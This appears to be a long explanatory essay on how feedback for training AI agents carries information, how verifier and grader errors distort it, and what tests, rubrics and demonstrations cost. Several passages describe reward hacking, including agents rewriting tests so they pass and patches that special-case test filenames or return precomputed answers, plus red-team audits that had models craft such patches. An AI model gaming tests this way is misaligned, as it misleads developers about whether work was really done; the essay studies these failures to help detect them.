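A pass/fail verdict conveys at most one bit on average, when passing and failing are equally likely. When 1% of runs pass, the average is 0.08 bits. Each pass then conveys 6.6 bits, but each failure conveys only 0.014 bits. A preference label also conveys at most one bit on average, and it takes two runs to obtain.

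A rubric of k criteria can carry up to k bits, which it does when the criteria are independent and each is equally likely to be met or missed. Adding up the verdicts discards much of this information. The median banking rubric of Dücker and colleagues has 104 items, so it could carry up to 104 bits, but with equal weights it would have only 105 possible totals, which carry at most 6.7 bits. The first rubric for the date bug, with weights of 3, 3, 2 and 1, has 16 possible patterns of verdicts (4 bits) and 10 possible totals (3.3 bits). A patch that respects the day-first setting but fails every other criterion would score 3, and so would a tidy patch with a new test that leaves the bug in place and breaks another date format. GRPO receives only the total, so it can't distinguish between these two patches.

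Each token in a demonstration carries −log₂ p bits of information, where p is the probability the model gave that token. Three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2 carry 3.5 bits in total, more than a test suite's pass-or-fail result for an entire run. According to Thinking Machines, reinforcement learning provides a fixed number of bits per attempt, regardless of length, while a signal on every token provides an amount that grows with the number of tokens.

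Feedback that carries more bits isn't necessarily more useful, because bits measure how surprising the feedback is, not how relevant. An engineer's session of 2,000 tokens at half a bit each carries 1,000 bits, but many of them describe her variable names and the order in which she opens files, while a good test uses its single bit to show whether the bug is gone. Thinking Machines cites earlier work in which student models picked up a teacher's style and confidence but not necessarily its factual accuracy. The number of bits also doesn't depend on whether the feedback is right, since a grader that tossed a coin for each of k criteria would still produce k bits.

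### Slips that compound

Imitation has another weakness that the bit count does not capture. In 2010 Ross and Bagnell analysed a learner that copies an expert but picks the wrong action with probability ε in the situations the expert meets. The learner's shortfall over H steps can grow in proportion to εH², up to a maximum of H, as *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) restates their result.

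If an agent has a 1% chance of slipping at each step, its chance of finishing a 50-step run without a slip is 0.99⁵⁰, or 60%. If it recovers immediately from each slip, it loses only the step where it slipped, and the expected loss is 50 × 0.01, or half a step. If it never recovers, it loses every step from the first slip onwards, and the expected loss is 10.9 steps. Doubling the run to 100 steps doubles the expected loss to 1 step with immediate recovery, but raises it to 37 steps without recovery, because a longer run has both more chances to slip and more steps to lose after a slip.

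The agent may fail to recover because the 1% applies only to situations in the expert's runs. *Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments* (2020) describes how a small error takes the learner to a state that the demonstrations don't contain, where it makes larger errors that lead to more unfamiliar states. For instance, if the agent edits an unused copy of the date function, the tests keep failing after a fix that looks correct, and the engineer's sessions may not include any situation like that.

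Training on the agent's own runs puts such states into the training data. In DAgger, which Thinking Machines names as an inspiration for on-policy distillation, the learner acts, an expert says what to do in the states the learner reached, and the learner is fine-tuned on those answers. On-policy distillation and reinforcement learning also train the agent in states it reached itself. If this training brings the error rate after a slip back to about 1%, the expected loss on a 50-step run falls from 10.9 steps towards half a step.

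That only works where recovery is possible. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* shows that in the worst case, being able to query an expert during training is no better than plain imitation. The proof uses an environment where errors must compound. This matters for agents because they can easily reverse a bad edit to a file but may not be able to reverse a payment to the wrong account.

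### One label per run or one per step

Step labels make learning easier than a single verdict on the whole run, but by less than one might expect given that verdicts on 50 steps can carry 50 times as many bits. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) proved in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* that a learner working from a fixed collection of runs needs more of them if it has only total rewards, but only by a factor that grows polynomially with the length of the run. Their method finds the step rewards whose sums best match the recorded totals, then passes those rewards to an ordinary learning algorithm. An action that appears in many runs gets credit or blame based on the pattern of totals across those runs.

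The result depends on coverage, meaning that the collection must include, often enough, the individual actions a good policy would take in the situations where it would take them. It need not include complete good runs, which can be exponentially harder to cover than single steps.

Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, found that to come within ε of the best policy on an H-step task, a learner needs on the order of H⁴/ε² runs if it sees only each run's total reward, and H³/ε² if every step is labelled. For a 50-step task, learning from totals therefore takes roughly 50 times as many runs, leaving constants aside. The number of labels is about the same, since each step-labelled run needs 50 of them. With preferences between whole runs, the number of runs needed grows with task length in the same way as with totals.

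All this assumes that the total is a sum of step rewards, but a test result isn't such a sum. Ren and Xie also studied tasks in which a run passes only if every step succeeds. The number of runs needed can then grow as 2^H, as with a combination lock that opens only when every digit is right. For 20 steps, their bound implies that a learner needs at least 262,000 runs to be sure of doing reasonably well. With labels on each step, the learner could find the digits one at a time. The date bug falls between these two cases. The tests pass only if the final code works, but not every step had to succeed, since the agent broke a format at turn 3 and repaired it at turn 5.

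Outcome labels can require far more attempts than step labels even when the learner explores for itself. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) gives an efficient method for learning from outcomes in many environments, but also a two-step task in which this gap grows exponentially with the number of unknown reward parameters.

*Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu, 2026) shows that the number of outcome rewards needed to train a language model grows with 1/α, where α is the probability that the starting model produces the correct response. Suppose a task requires ten decisions and the agent gets each right half the time. It will complete the task in one attempt out of 1,024 on average. If something checked each decision before the agent moved on, the agent would need two tries per decision on average, or 20 in all. The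 proof covers a simplified model in which only the last layer learns and every task has exactly one correct response. Real software bugs usually have many acceptable fixes, which raises α.

Step labels don't have to come from people. Jia and colleagues prove that if a developer can restart runs from intermediate points, an action's advantage can serve as its step reward. The advantage is how far the action raises the expected final reward above what the policy would otherwise get. Using the expected final reward without subtracting what the policy would otherwise get can lead to worse policies.

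### What random errors do to the signal

The results so far take the labels to be correct on average. Now let a verifier pass wrong runs at a false-positive rate FP and fail right runs at a false-negative rate FN, with errors that strike at random within each group. A right run then earns 1 − FN on average and a wrong run earns FP. Subtracting the group's mean removes whatever the two have in common and leaves the gap between them:

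J = (1 − FN) − FP = 1 − FP − FN

A perfect verifier has a J of 1. If a verifier has 10% false positives and 20% false negatives, correct runs get an average reward of 0.8 and incorrect runs get 0.1, so J is the difference, 0.7. If half the runs are correct, the mean reward is 0.45, and the expected advantage before any scaling is +0.35 for correct runs and −0.35 for incorrect ones. Without verifier errors these would be +0.5 and −0.5, so the errors shrink the update to 70% of its size but don't change its direction.

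In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) extended this analysis to GRPO. In their model, when J is positive, the probability of wrong solutions shrinks towards zero, and noise affects only how fast. When J is zero, as it is for a verifier that passes everything, the policy has no systematic direction. When J is negative, wrong solutions take over. They reproduced this turning point at zero in training runs with injected errors.

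GRPO also divides by the group's standard deviation, which the errors change. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) therefore offers a correction that is exact for Dr. GRPO, which skips the division, and approximate for GRPO. With the division, Rad and colleagues find an expected gap between right and wrong runs of

J / √(q(1 − q))

where q is the share of runs that pass. On hard tasks this is much worse than J alone suggests. If the agent solves a task 1% of the time, the error rates above raise the share of passes from 1% to 10.7%, and the gap falls from 10.05 to 2.26, which is 23% of its clean value and not 70%. About 93% of the passing runs are wrong. The average update still favours right solutions, but many small groups will contain no passes except mistakes.

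In the formula, the gap also depends on the kind of error. On a task with a 10% success rate, a 30% false negative rate alone leaves a gap of 2.74, while a 30% false positive rate alone leaves 1.45, although J is 0.7 in both cases.

The derivation fails when errors aren't random. Suppose that in 1% of its failed attempts at a task, the agent has rewritten the tests so that they pass. If the verifier makes no other mistakes, its false-positive rate is 1% and J is 0.99, which looks excellent. But training reinforces the rewrites along with the real fixes. As rewrites make up more of the failures, the false-positive rate rises towards 100% and J falls towards zero. Gupta and Joshi call such errors exploitable, and note that no equivalent theory exists for them under GRPO.

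The prediction has limits even when errors are random. If the agent never produces a correct run, training has no correct run to reinforce. According to Gupta and Joshi, a penalty for drifting from the starting model makes training settle at a mix of right and wrong solutions that depends on J, so noise lowers final accuracy as well as slowing training. One family of models even improved on mathematics tests when trained with random rewards, for which J is zero, and researchers still disagree about why.

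### When a proxy can be gamed

A test suite or rubric is a proxy for the reward that the developer really cares about. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy unhackable if raising its expected value can never lower the expected true reward. A proxy is therefore gameable if there are two policies, π₁ and π₂, such that

proxy(π₂) > proxy(π₁) but true(π₂) < true(π₁)

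Suppose policy π₁ fixes the date bug in 50% of attempts and fails the tests without changing them in the rest. Policy π₂ fixes the bug in 40%, rewrites the tests so that they pass in 30%, and fails the unchanged tests in the other 30%. From π₁ to π₂, the test reward rises from 0.5 to 0.7 while the share of real fixes falls from 0.5 to 0.4, so the tests are gameable.

By this definition, nearly every proxy is hackable. A proxy that ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does is safe. Otherwise, if policies can mix behaviours in any proportion, Skalse and colleagues show that a proxy is unhackable only when it or the true reward is constant. Expected reward is linear in how often each behaviour occurs, so if neither reward is constant and they rank policies differently, some change in behaviour raises the proxy and lowers the true reward. The theorem proves that such a change exists,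 but not that training will make it. Useful unhackable proxies do exist when the set of policies is finite.

*Correlated Proxies* offers a narrower definition, which *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates. The definition covers only proxies that correlate with the true reward on the runs of some reference policy, such as the model before training. Such a proxy is hackable if the policy that maximises it earns less true reward than the reference policy. Tests with a loophole would not count as hackable if an agent trained to maximise its score on them still fixed at least as many bugs as before. This definition seems closer to what a developer needs to know, but it is harder to check because it depends on a policy that doesn't exist yet.

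### Why the training record cannot expose accepted errors

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, studied when training raises the reward but makes a policy less correct. They simulated simple policies learning from a fixed verifier that accepts some wrong answers. When wrong answers made up 10% of accepted ones at the start, correctness improved. At 30% it improved and then declined, and at 50% it declined throughout. The reward rose in all three cases, so a developer watching only the reward would have missed the declines.

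Moya and colleagues then proved that closer study of the same data wouldn't help detect the verifier's errors. They assume that the verifier never changes and never rejects correct work, and that the training record holds every task, response, reward and gradient but no other evidence of correctness. Every patch that the tests accept might be correct, or some might be wrong in a way the tests don't cover. The tests return the same verdicts in both cases, so the rewards, the updates and the resulting models have the same distribution too. Any alarm based on this record therefore goes off equally often whether or not there are errors.

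Knowing that errors exist isn't enough to locate them. For any accepted response, a monitor's guess about whether it is correct will be wrong at least half the time under one of the possibilities. Changing training based on the record alone also can't guarantee fewer accepted errors without risking fewer correct responses, because a change that helps under one possibility does harm under another.

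These proofs allow every notion of correctness that fits the verifier's verdicts, including odd ones. A reviewer who opens run 4 and sees rewritten tests knows that this isn't a fix, but she is relying on her own understanding of the task, which isn't in the record. The result rules out guarantees based on the rewards alone, but people, or graders that understand the task, may still catch errors.

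Moya and colleagues propose auditing some of the accepted responses to get their true labels, then using those labels to discourage known errors without slowing the rise in acceptance. They tested this on a small language model using a digit-replacement task designed to encourage gaming. Ordinary GRPO ended with 99.4% of responses accepted but only 2.2% correct. Auditing a quarter of the accepted responses raised the share of correct responses to 95.2%.

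## Audits of how often people, graders and programs judge wrongly

An audit checks the labels on a fixed set of outputs against a better reference, such as a second expert's judgment, a stricter test or a known correct fix. Audits are necessary because the rewards recorded in training don't show which accepted runs were wrong. The reference may contain mistakes too, and for preferences it is often just another person's judgment.

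### How often people agree

The contractors who ranked replies for Ouyang and colleagues in 2022 agreed with each other on about 73% of comparisons, compared with the 50% expected from random choices. Agreement depends heavily on how close the two outputs are in quality. When Rafailov and colleagues had people compare summaries of forum posts, two people agreed 65% of the time if the methods that produced the summaries were nearly equal, and 87% of the time if one method was clearly worse.

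If every pair had a right answer and each person independently missed it at the same rate e, two people would disagree on a share 2e(1 − e) of the pairs. Disagreement on 27% would then mean that each person is wrong about 16% of the time. But some disagreement isn't error. One reviewer may prefer the small date fix because it is easy to check, while another may want the whole module cleaned up, and no better reference exists to show which choice is right.

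Rubric criteria ask narrower questions, and people agree on them more often. For a data set called BankerVerifierBench, Dücker and colleagues had two practising investment bankers independently mark 2,464 criteria across 24 tasks. The bankers gave the same verdict on 92.1% of them. Some of that agreement is luck, because most criteria are met: the final labels mark 66.3% as met and 33.7% as unmet. Two people who gave verdicts at random in those proportions would agree on

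0.663² + 0.337² = 0.553

or about 55% of the criteria. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by measuring how much of the possible improvement over chance the judges achieved:

κ = (0.921 − 0.553) / (1 − 0.553) = 0.82

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. Agreement on 73% of preference pairs, when chance agreement is 50%, gives a kappa of only 0.46. If the bankers' mistakes were independent, each banker would be wrong on about 4% of criteria, or about four in a typical rubric of 104. The bankers were specialists and had far more specific questions to answer than the contractors, so these figures don't show that bankers are more careful. Agreement on the criteria also doesn't show that the criteria describe good banking work.

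### Model graders on the bankers' rubrics

A senior reviewer settled the bankers' disagreements and corrected some labels. Dücker and colleagues then used the resulting labels to test four model graders. AutoRubric reads the record of the agent's run, including its tool calls, but cannot open the files the agent produced. Archipelago reads text extracted from the files that changed. Agent-as-a-Judge opens files with its own tools, following a fixed sequence of steps. Gandalf, which the team built, works inside the agent's environment on a copy of its files, and chooses which files to open and what code to run for each criterion. The team also tested the graders on 396 criteria from personal-productivity tasks, such as sending messages and arranging bookings. All the results below use Gemini 3 Flash as the underlying model. The last two columns come from the published counts of each kind of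 error.

| Grader | What it inspects | Wrong verdicts, banking | Wrong verdicts, productivity | Unmet criteria accepted, productivity | Met criteria rejected, productivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gandalf | Files and tools in the agent's environment | 9.2% | 5.3% | 6.2% | 3.9% |
| AutoRubric | Record of the run only | 11.1% | 7.6% | 9.7% | 4.4% |
| Archipelago | Text extracted from changed files | 10.3% | 21.8% | 2.5% | 50.2% |
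| Agent-as-a-Judge | Files, in a fixed sequence of steps | 18.5% | 19.8% | 20.6% | 18.6% |

A grader that marked every banking criterion as met would be wrong on 33.7% of them, and even the weakest of these graders is wrong less often than that. Gandalf's error rate is still about twice the 4% estimated for a single banker.

Graders that could open the files were not always more accurate. On the banking tasks, AutoRubric came within two percentage points of Gandalf without opening any files, while Agent-as-a-Judge opened files and did much worse. The record of a run often shows which values the agent wrote, which may be enough to judge many criteria. The gap between Gandalf and AutoRubric was wider where the grader had to recompute a figure, with errors of 7.0% for Gandalf and 11.8% for AutoRubric. On the productivity tasks, Archipelago rejected half of the criteria that the agent had met,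 perhaps because the text of the files didn't show whether the agent had sent a message.

In a separate test, Dücker and colleagues gave Gandalf extra data tools and written guidance on banking conventions, but neither detectably changed its overall accuracy. They suggest this is because the agents had already copied the relevant data into their files, and many criteria state the expected number anyway. RewardKit, a similar grader from another team, was about as accurate as Gandalf with most models. The approach they share plausibly matters more than Gandalf's details, although these tests compared whole systems and used only one run per task. The productivity data are not public.

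Two graders with similar accuracy can make opposite kinds of mistakes. On the banking tasks, Gandalf accepted 13.8% of the unmet criteria and rejected 6.8% of the met ones. With GPT-6.1-Sol as its model, it accepted 2.7% of the unmet criteria and rejected 16.3% of the met ones. J, the gap in average reward between right and wrong work, is 0.79 for the first version and 0.81 for the second. Both would therefore give a similar training signal if their errors were random. But if an agent can learn to trigger the errors, it has far fewer false positives to exploit in the stricter version.

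In other audits of rubrics, graders tended to err toward accepting criteria. Gupta and Joshi report that other researchers compared a weak grader's verdicts with those of a panel of leading models. On medical rubrics, the grader accepted 10.3% of unmet criteria and rejected 6.8% of met ones. On science rubrics, the rates were 19.8% and 4.4%. Difficulty also affects accuracy here. On the harder half of a set of disputed rubric items, 18 graders had balanced accuracies between 56% and 85%, where guessing would score 50%.

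### Graders on phone and computer tasks

When an agent operates apps, success usually depends on what it changed. In *GAIA2*, Froger, Andrews and colleagues (2026) describe a simulated smartphone with email, calendar, shopping and other apps. They labelled 450 agent runs by hand and compared two ways of judging them automatically. One, a language model on its own, agreed with the labels on 72% of runs. It accepted 83% of the successful runs (its recall), but only 53% of the runs it accepted had succeeded (its precision). These figures imply that just under a third of the runs were successful and that the model accepted about a third of the failures.

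The second method compares each action that changes something, such as sending an email, with a list of correct actions that annotators wrote for the task. A program checks that rigid details such as contact IDs match exactly, and a language model judges only flexible ones such as the wording of a message. The method also checks order and timing, but it doesn't limit how much the agent reads and searches. The method agreed with the labels on 98% of runs, with a precision of 99% and a recall of 95%. Someone has to write the list first, which is much easier for updating a contact than for preparing a presentation.

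On a real desktop, there may be no record of actions to compare. In *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation*, Sumyk and Kosovan (2026) used a vision-language model, which can read images as well as text, to judge runs from the instruction and the final screenshot. A screenshot of a closed text editor cannot show whether the agent saved the file. They wrote 7,560 tasks for macOS, Windows and Linux and set aside a third of them to measure the grader's mistakes. The grader's rates of false positives and false negatives differed between operating systems, so they estimated the rates separately for each system.

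### Answer checkers mostly reject good work

An answer checker uses rules written by programmers to extract the final answer from a response and compare it with a key. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, collected 8,000 responses to questions from four mathematics training sets. GPT-4o labelled whether each response matched the key, and on a sample of 1,000 its labels agreed with human judgements at a kappa of 0.93. Three common checkers had precision above 99%, so almost every answer they accepted was correct. But on average they accepted only 86% of the correct answers, and only 78% on the hardest set. A checker may fail to match "3 hours" with "180 minutes", or 0.5π with 90° when the answer is an angle.

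The checkers missed more correct answers from stronger models because, according to Huang and colleagues, only strong models solve the complex questions whose answers the rules handle badly. The problem is worse outside mathematics, where one of the same checkers recognised only 47% of the correct answers to a set of general science questions.

*General-Reasoner* (2025) reports a still lower figure. A rule-based checker accepted, on average, only 22.2% of 50,000 answers that Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash had judged correct, many of them from outside mathematics. The two disagreed most when the answer was a list or text. Because the reference judgments came from a model, some of the rejected answers may have been wrong. Still, a checker designed for mathematics can clearly be a poor judge of answers in other forms.

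Many of these mistakes come from how developers configure the software. Gupta and Joshi, who survey 58 studies of faulty rewards, cite an audit that tested checkers on mathematically identical rewrites of reference answers. Depending on the configuration, the checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewrites. Two configurations of the same library disagreed on half of them. The audit also found that one checker always accepts answers that are off by one when the correct number is 10,000 or more.

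Asking a language model to compare the answers removes some false rejections but can introduce false acceptances. In one comparison that Gupta and Joshi report, on 500 mathematics problems, a rule-based checker had 10.4% false negatives and no false positives. A language model did worse on both, with 16.2% false negatives and 33.6% false positives. Some models approve responses that contain no answer. Llama-3-70B, a 2024 model, accepted single symbols and stock openings such as "let's think" 80.6% of the time on average. Huang and colleagues got better results by consulting a small model only when the rules rejected an answer. This recognised about three percentage points more of the correct answers while keeping precision above 98%.

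### Software tests can accept a wrong patch

Tests tend to err in the other direction, accepting wrong solutions, because they cover only the cases their author included. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) looked for wrong patches that pass the tests for 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks. For each task, Claude Sonnet 4 saw the bug report, the tests and the start of the reference fix, then proposed up to three patches meant to pass without solving the problem. At least one patch passed on 14 of the 49 tasks (28.6%). Gupta and Joshi's survey quotes 28.5%, from the audit's first version.

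That figure was too high. Rajan later compared every passing patch with the reference fix, first line by line and then by running both on 6 to 12 inputs. On three of the 14 tasks, the supposedly wrong patches were the same as the reference fix, apart from trivial differences. The corrected rate is 11 of 49, or 22.4%. The remaining patches are often blatantly wrong. For example, one applies the settings for an encrypted connection only when the files have the exact names used in the test.

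Even the corrected rate depends on the attacker as well as the tests. With a newer attacker, Claude Sonnet 5.5, the tests accepted a patch that behaved differently from the reference fix in an average of 57.8% of tasks. Hiding the reference fix from that model reduced the rate to 32.0%. A patch that behaves differently can still be legitimate, so Rajan also gives a stricter count of only the tasks where the difference appears on an input described in the bug report. By that count, the rates are 8.2% for the older attacker and 21.8% for the newer one. The tasks come from only two of the benchmark's 12 repositories.

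Even when a task's tests would accept a wrong patch, an agent trying to fix the bug will not always submit one. Rajan examined 1,344 passing patches by five top models on DeepSWE, another set of coding tasks, and confirmed 12 as wrong (0.9%). Rajan counts a patch as wrong only if it behaves differently from the reference fix on a stated requirement and three model reviews agree that it is wrong, and describes the 0.9% as a lower bound. TestJack, another audit of the same benchmark, rejected 43.5% of passing runs. It writes new tests for requirements that a patch may violate and keeps those that the reference fix passes. The gap shows how much an error rate can depend on the auditor's definition of a wrong patch, although the two audits also covered different models and runs.

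Tests can also reject correct work. Rajan cites an OpenAI audit of 138 hard tasks from SWE-bench Verified, which found that at least 59.4% had tests that rejected correct solutions. The rate for the full benchmark may well be lower, since faulty tests make a task look hard. Tests written by language models are especially prone to rejecting correct work. When Rajan had a model write new tests to catch the wrong patches, 65 of the 105 that gave a clear result rejected the reference fix. A model grader was a poor substitute for running the tests. It was wrong in 30 of the 61 cases where it said a test would block the wrong patch and running the test could show whether it did.

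Comparing tests with rubrics can also show what the tests miss. Raghavendra and colleagues found that their model-written rubrics usually agreed with the tests of SWE-bench Verified. A randomly chosen passing patch had an 88.6% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen failing one. For patches that passed the tests but scored below 0.7 on the rubric, GPT-5 rated 54% of the rubric's objections as useful, for instance because the patch had missed the root cause of the bug. It rated the other 46% as redundant, overly prescriptive or mistaken. A low rubric score on a passing patch is therefore a good reason to inspect the patch, but weak evidence that it is wrong.

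### Mistakes in demonstrations

Developers often use tests to select demonstrations, keeping a model's runs only if they pass. Any wrong run that passes then becomes an example to imitate. Rajan checked SWE-smith, a public collection of 5,016 such runs that its developers had used to fine-tune a coding agent. Among 873 runs whose patch differed from the reference fix, 19.4% gave a different result from the reference on a case that the bug report describes. Many of these differences were harmless, such as a different order of items. A model reviewer judged 6.9% of the 873 to be wrong fixes. One of these checks for the random numbers used in the test and returns answers from a prepared table.

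The same method gave 5.4% for 485 runs from a second collection, R2E-Gym, and 2.3% for 384 runs from a third, Open-SWE-Traces. No person checked these verdicts. On SWE-smith, a second model reviewer agreed with the first at a kappa of 0.58. The estimate there is 6.4% if a patch counts as wrong only when both reviewers call it wrong, and 10.5% if one is enough. Even when models agree, they may be making the same mistake. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which the verdicts of nine leading models were so correlated that they were worth about two independent votes.

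*Recovering Policy-Induced Errors* (2026), a paper on agents that operate graphical interfaces, notes that successful runs may include wrong actions while failed runs contain useful ones. Its method uses model critics to pick out the correct steps from both and trains only on those. *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* (2026) warns of the opposite problem, in which a cleaned-up transcript hides failed tool calls and retries. For instance, deleting the engineer's faulty first edit from her session on the date bug would also delete her example of how to recover from it.

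*Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes raw human demonstrations as often noisy and incomplete, but gives no rate. One problem is that a recording may not match its instruction. According to *Small Models, Big Results* (2025), annotators confirmed that the steps matched the stated goal in Mind2Web, a set of 2,350 demonstrations on websites, but AndroidControl, with 15,283 demonstrations on phones, had no such check. If the task was to delete all emails from a certain sender and there were none, the recording shows no deletions, and a viewer could not work out the goal.

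Android in the Wild, a much larger collection, has 715,000 recordings but only about 30,000 distinct instructions, an average of 24 recordings per instruction. *Android in the Zoo* (2024) found many cases where the screenshots didn't match the instruction. For *AMEX* (2024), people re-examined two subsets of the test data. They removed repeated screenshots, then compared the original labels with a trained agent's actions, and judged the agent to be right more often than the labels. Scoring the agent against the original labels would have counted some of its correct actions as mistakes.

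Older audits of model-written demonstrations found much higher error rates than Rajan's, though they count any faulty example rather than wrong final results. *GUICourse* (2024) sampled about 400 web-navigation examples generated by GPT-4V and found only about 55% of them accurate, so a hired company corrected or deleted the faulty ones. *Quality Matters* (2024) examined two sets of tool-calling examples, ToolBench and ToolAlpaca, and found by its automated measures that over a third of the examples in each had errors in the parameters passed to a tool. Current models would probably write better examples, but these data sets show why developers should check a sample before training on the rest.

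Mechanical faults are easier to find, and they persist in recent data. *From Language to Action in Arabic* (2026) reports an audit of 50,810 tool-calling examples that found empty queries, values that the tools don't allow and duplicated tool definitions. Some prompts listed so many tools that the software cut them off. *IdeaTrail* (2026) reports a similar audit of 1,170 long runs by research agents. Eleven tool calls had no function name, and two runs ended on a tool's output instead of the agent's reply. In 723 runs, the agent's software reused the ID that links a call to its result, in one case 36 times. Training code that relies on unique IDs could attach a result to the wrong call. A program can detect all of these faults, but it can't assess the quality of the agent's research.

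### Why error rates change during training

Nearly all of these audits judge a fixed set of outputs, whereas training keeps changing the outputs. Even if a grader's error rates stay constant, the share of accepted runs that actually succeeded depends on how often the agent succeeds. For the model grader that Froger and colleagues tested, that share would be only 22% if the agent succeeded in 10% of its attempts, but 91% if it succeeded in 80%.

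A grader's error rates also change with the strength of the model it grades and the difficulty of the problems. Gupta and Joshi cite a test of a model grader that had no answer key. The grader rejected 68% of the wrong answers from weak models but only 17% of those from strong ones, presumably because a strong model's mistakes look more convincing. It also rejected 49.0% of the correct answers to the hardest quarter of the problems, compared with 0.6% for the easiest quarter. Training moves an agent towards more convincing mistakes and harder problems.

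This test compared different models and did not follow one model through training. Direct evidence is scarce, but Gupta and Joshi report one training experiment with medical rubrics. With a weak grader, the share of newly credited criteria that the agent had not really met rose from 39% to 65%. There was no such trend with a strong grader. Developers can update the grader as the agent changes. Hu and colleagues describe WebRL, a system for training web agents, which does this by training its reward model on the agent's own current runs. They still consider it an open problem to keep a grader reliable when an agent trains against it for a long time.

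## Accounts of what each kind of feedback costs

A developer pays for feedback in two parts. The set-up cost S covers everything that has to exist before the first judgement, such as a rubric or an environment with tests. The judgement cost c recurs with every verdict. For n verdicts, the bill is

S + n · c

and the average price of a verdict is S/n + c. Suppose an engineer charges $500 to write good tests for the date bug, and each test run costs a tenth of a cent. Alternatively, engineers could compare pairs of attempts at $20 a pair, which is ten minutes' work at $120 an hour. The comparisons need hardly any set-up, so they are cheaper for up to about 25 pairs. But if the agent makes 64 attempts at the bug in each of five training runs, there are 160 pairs, and comparing them costs $3,200. The tests check all 320 attempts for 32 cents on top of the initial $500.

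A demonstration needs no further verdicts, because the model simply imitates it. However, the hundredth demonstration costs about as much as the first.

### The price of an expert's run

The banking tasks that Dücker and colleagues used for their audit, part of a set of 100 called BankerToolBench, take five hours each. El Chmouri (2025) reported in *OpenAI looks to replace the drudgery of junior bankers’ workload*, based on documents Bloomberg had seen, that OpenAI was paying more than 100 former investment bankers $150 an hour to write prompts and build financial models. At that rate, demonstrating one five-hour task would cost $750 in pay.

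A lab that hires an expert through a vendor pays more than the expert receives. Mercor, which supplies experts to AI labs, pays about two thirds of its revenue to its contractors, according to a report by The Information, based on a financial document and relayed by 茄子 (2026) in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*. If the banker's $750 is two thirds of the price, the lab pays about $1,125.

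Chinese prices are of the same order of magnitude. *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), an article on the Chinese business news site 虎嗅网, reports prices for recorded work from several people who know the industry. Sellers ask 1,000 to 3,000 yuan (about $150 to $440) for some records of a user's actions, and about 10,000 yuan ($1,480) for a record of workplace activity that includes the full process. These asking prices may not reflect an expert's time. For example, one potential seller was an app company that already held such records from its own users.

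Pay differs widely both between and within fields. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), which relays a Bloomberg report, lists advertised rates of up to $400 an hour for civil rights attorneys, $170 for condensed matter physicists and up to $120 for software engineers. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* collected advertised pay from public job boards between 7 November and 4 December 2026. For finance and accounting, the median ranged from $18 an hour on one platform to $180 on another, partly because platforms hire in different countries.

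Demonstrations from models are far cheaper. Dücker and colleagues spent $14.36 on model usage to generate 24 runs of the banking tasks, or about $0.60 per run. If one run in four were good enough to imitate, a usable demonstration would cost $2.40, but the developer would still need a reliable way to pick out the good runs.

### Human labels cost the same every time

Platforms advertise hourly pay for rating work, so the price of a preference label depends on how long the comparison takes. A listing on the AITraining.jobs page *Technical Interviewer, AI Expert at Weekday, $50–$60/hr* pays $40 to $70 an hour for evaluating prompts and responses. The contractors who compared video clips for Christiano and colleagues in 2017 typically answered within five seconds, and such a label would cost less than ten cents even at $70 an hour. If a reviewer needed half an hour to compare two long agent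 runs, that label would cost $20 to $35.

Dücker and colleagues sampled 24 of the 100 banking tasks because their budget for human labels allowed no more, although generating runs for all 100 would have cost only about $60. If a banker earning $150 an hour spent one minute on each criterion, marking a run against a typical rubric of 104 criteria would take 1.7 hours and cost $260, more than 400 times the cost of producing the run.

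Training a reward model turns part of this recurring cost into a set-up cost, because the developer buys a fixed number of human comparisons no matter how many outputs need scores. The saving lasts until those comparisons become outdated and the developer has to buy new ones.

### Rubrics and environments cost most at the start

A rubric for a professional task takes hours to write. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese news feature about people who train AI, follows a contractor who answered an advertisement for writing work at $45 an hour and up. On her project, several hundred people wrote questions for a chatbot, an ideal answer to each, and a detailed list of what made the answer ideal. Each task took several hours. If that means three to five hours, the question, answer and rubric together cost at least $135 to $225 in pay. A lawyer at $400 an hour would cost $1,200 to $2,000 for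 the same time. According to 虎嗅网, some tasks need 40 or 50 criteria, or more than 100, and longer rubrics cost more.

Models can write rubrics too. *RubricHub* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used models to write about 110,000 because having experts write them was too expensive at that scale. At $135 to $225 each, hand-written rubrics would have cost roughly $15 million to $25 million. Several models drafted criteria for each question, and a model merged the drafts, then compared two strong answers to find stricter criteria that would separate excellent answers from good ones. Training with these rubrics led to a score of 62.1 on a medical benchmark, compared with 47.7 for the earlier rubrics of Gunjal and colleagues. But models also wrote the earlier rubrics, so the comparison doesn't show how either set would fare against rubrics from experts.

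For agents, the set-up usually includes an environment. In early 2026, Barber and Denain, writing for the research institute Epoch AI, gathered prices from 18 people at AI labs and companies that build environments. Most tasks cost $200 to $2,000, including both the prompt and the check. A complex software task could cost $20,000, but this was rare. Buyers paid four to five times as much for a task or environment if the vendor could not sell it to other labs.

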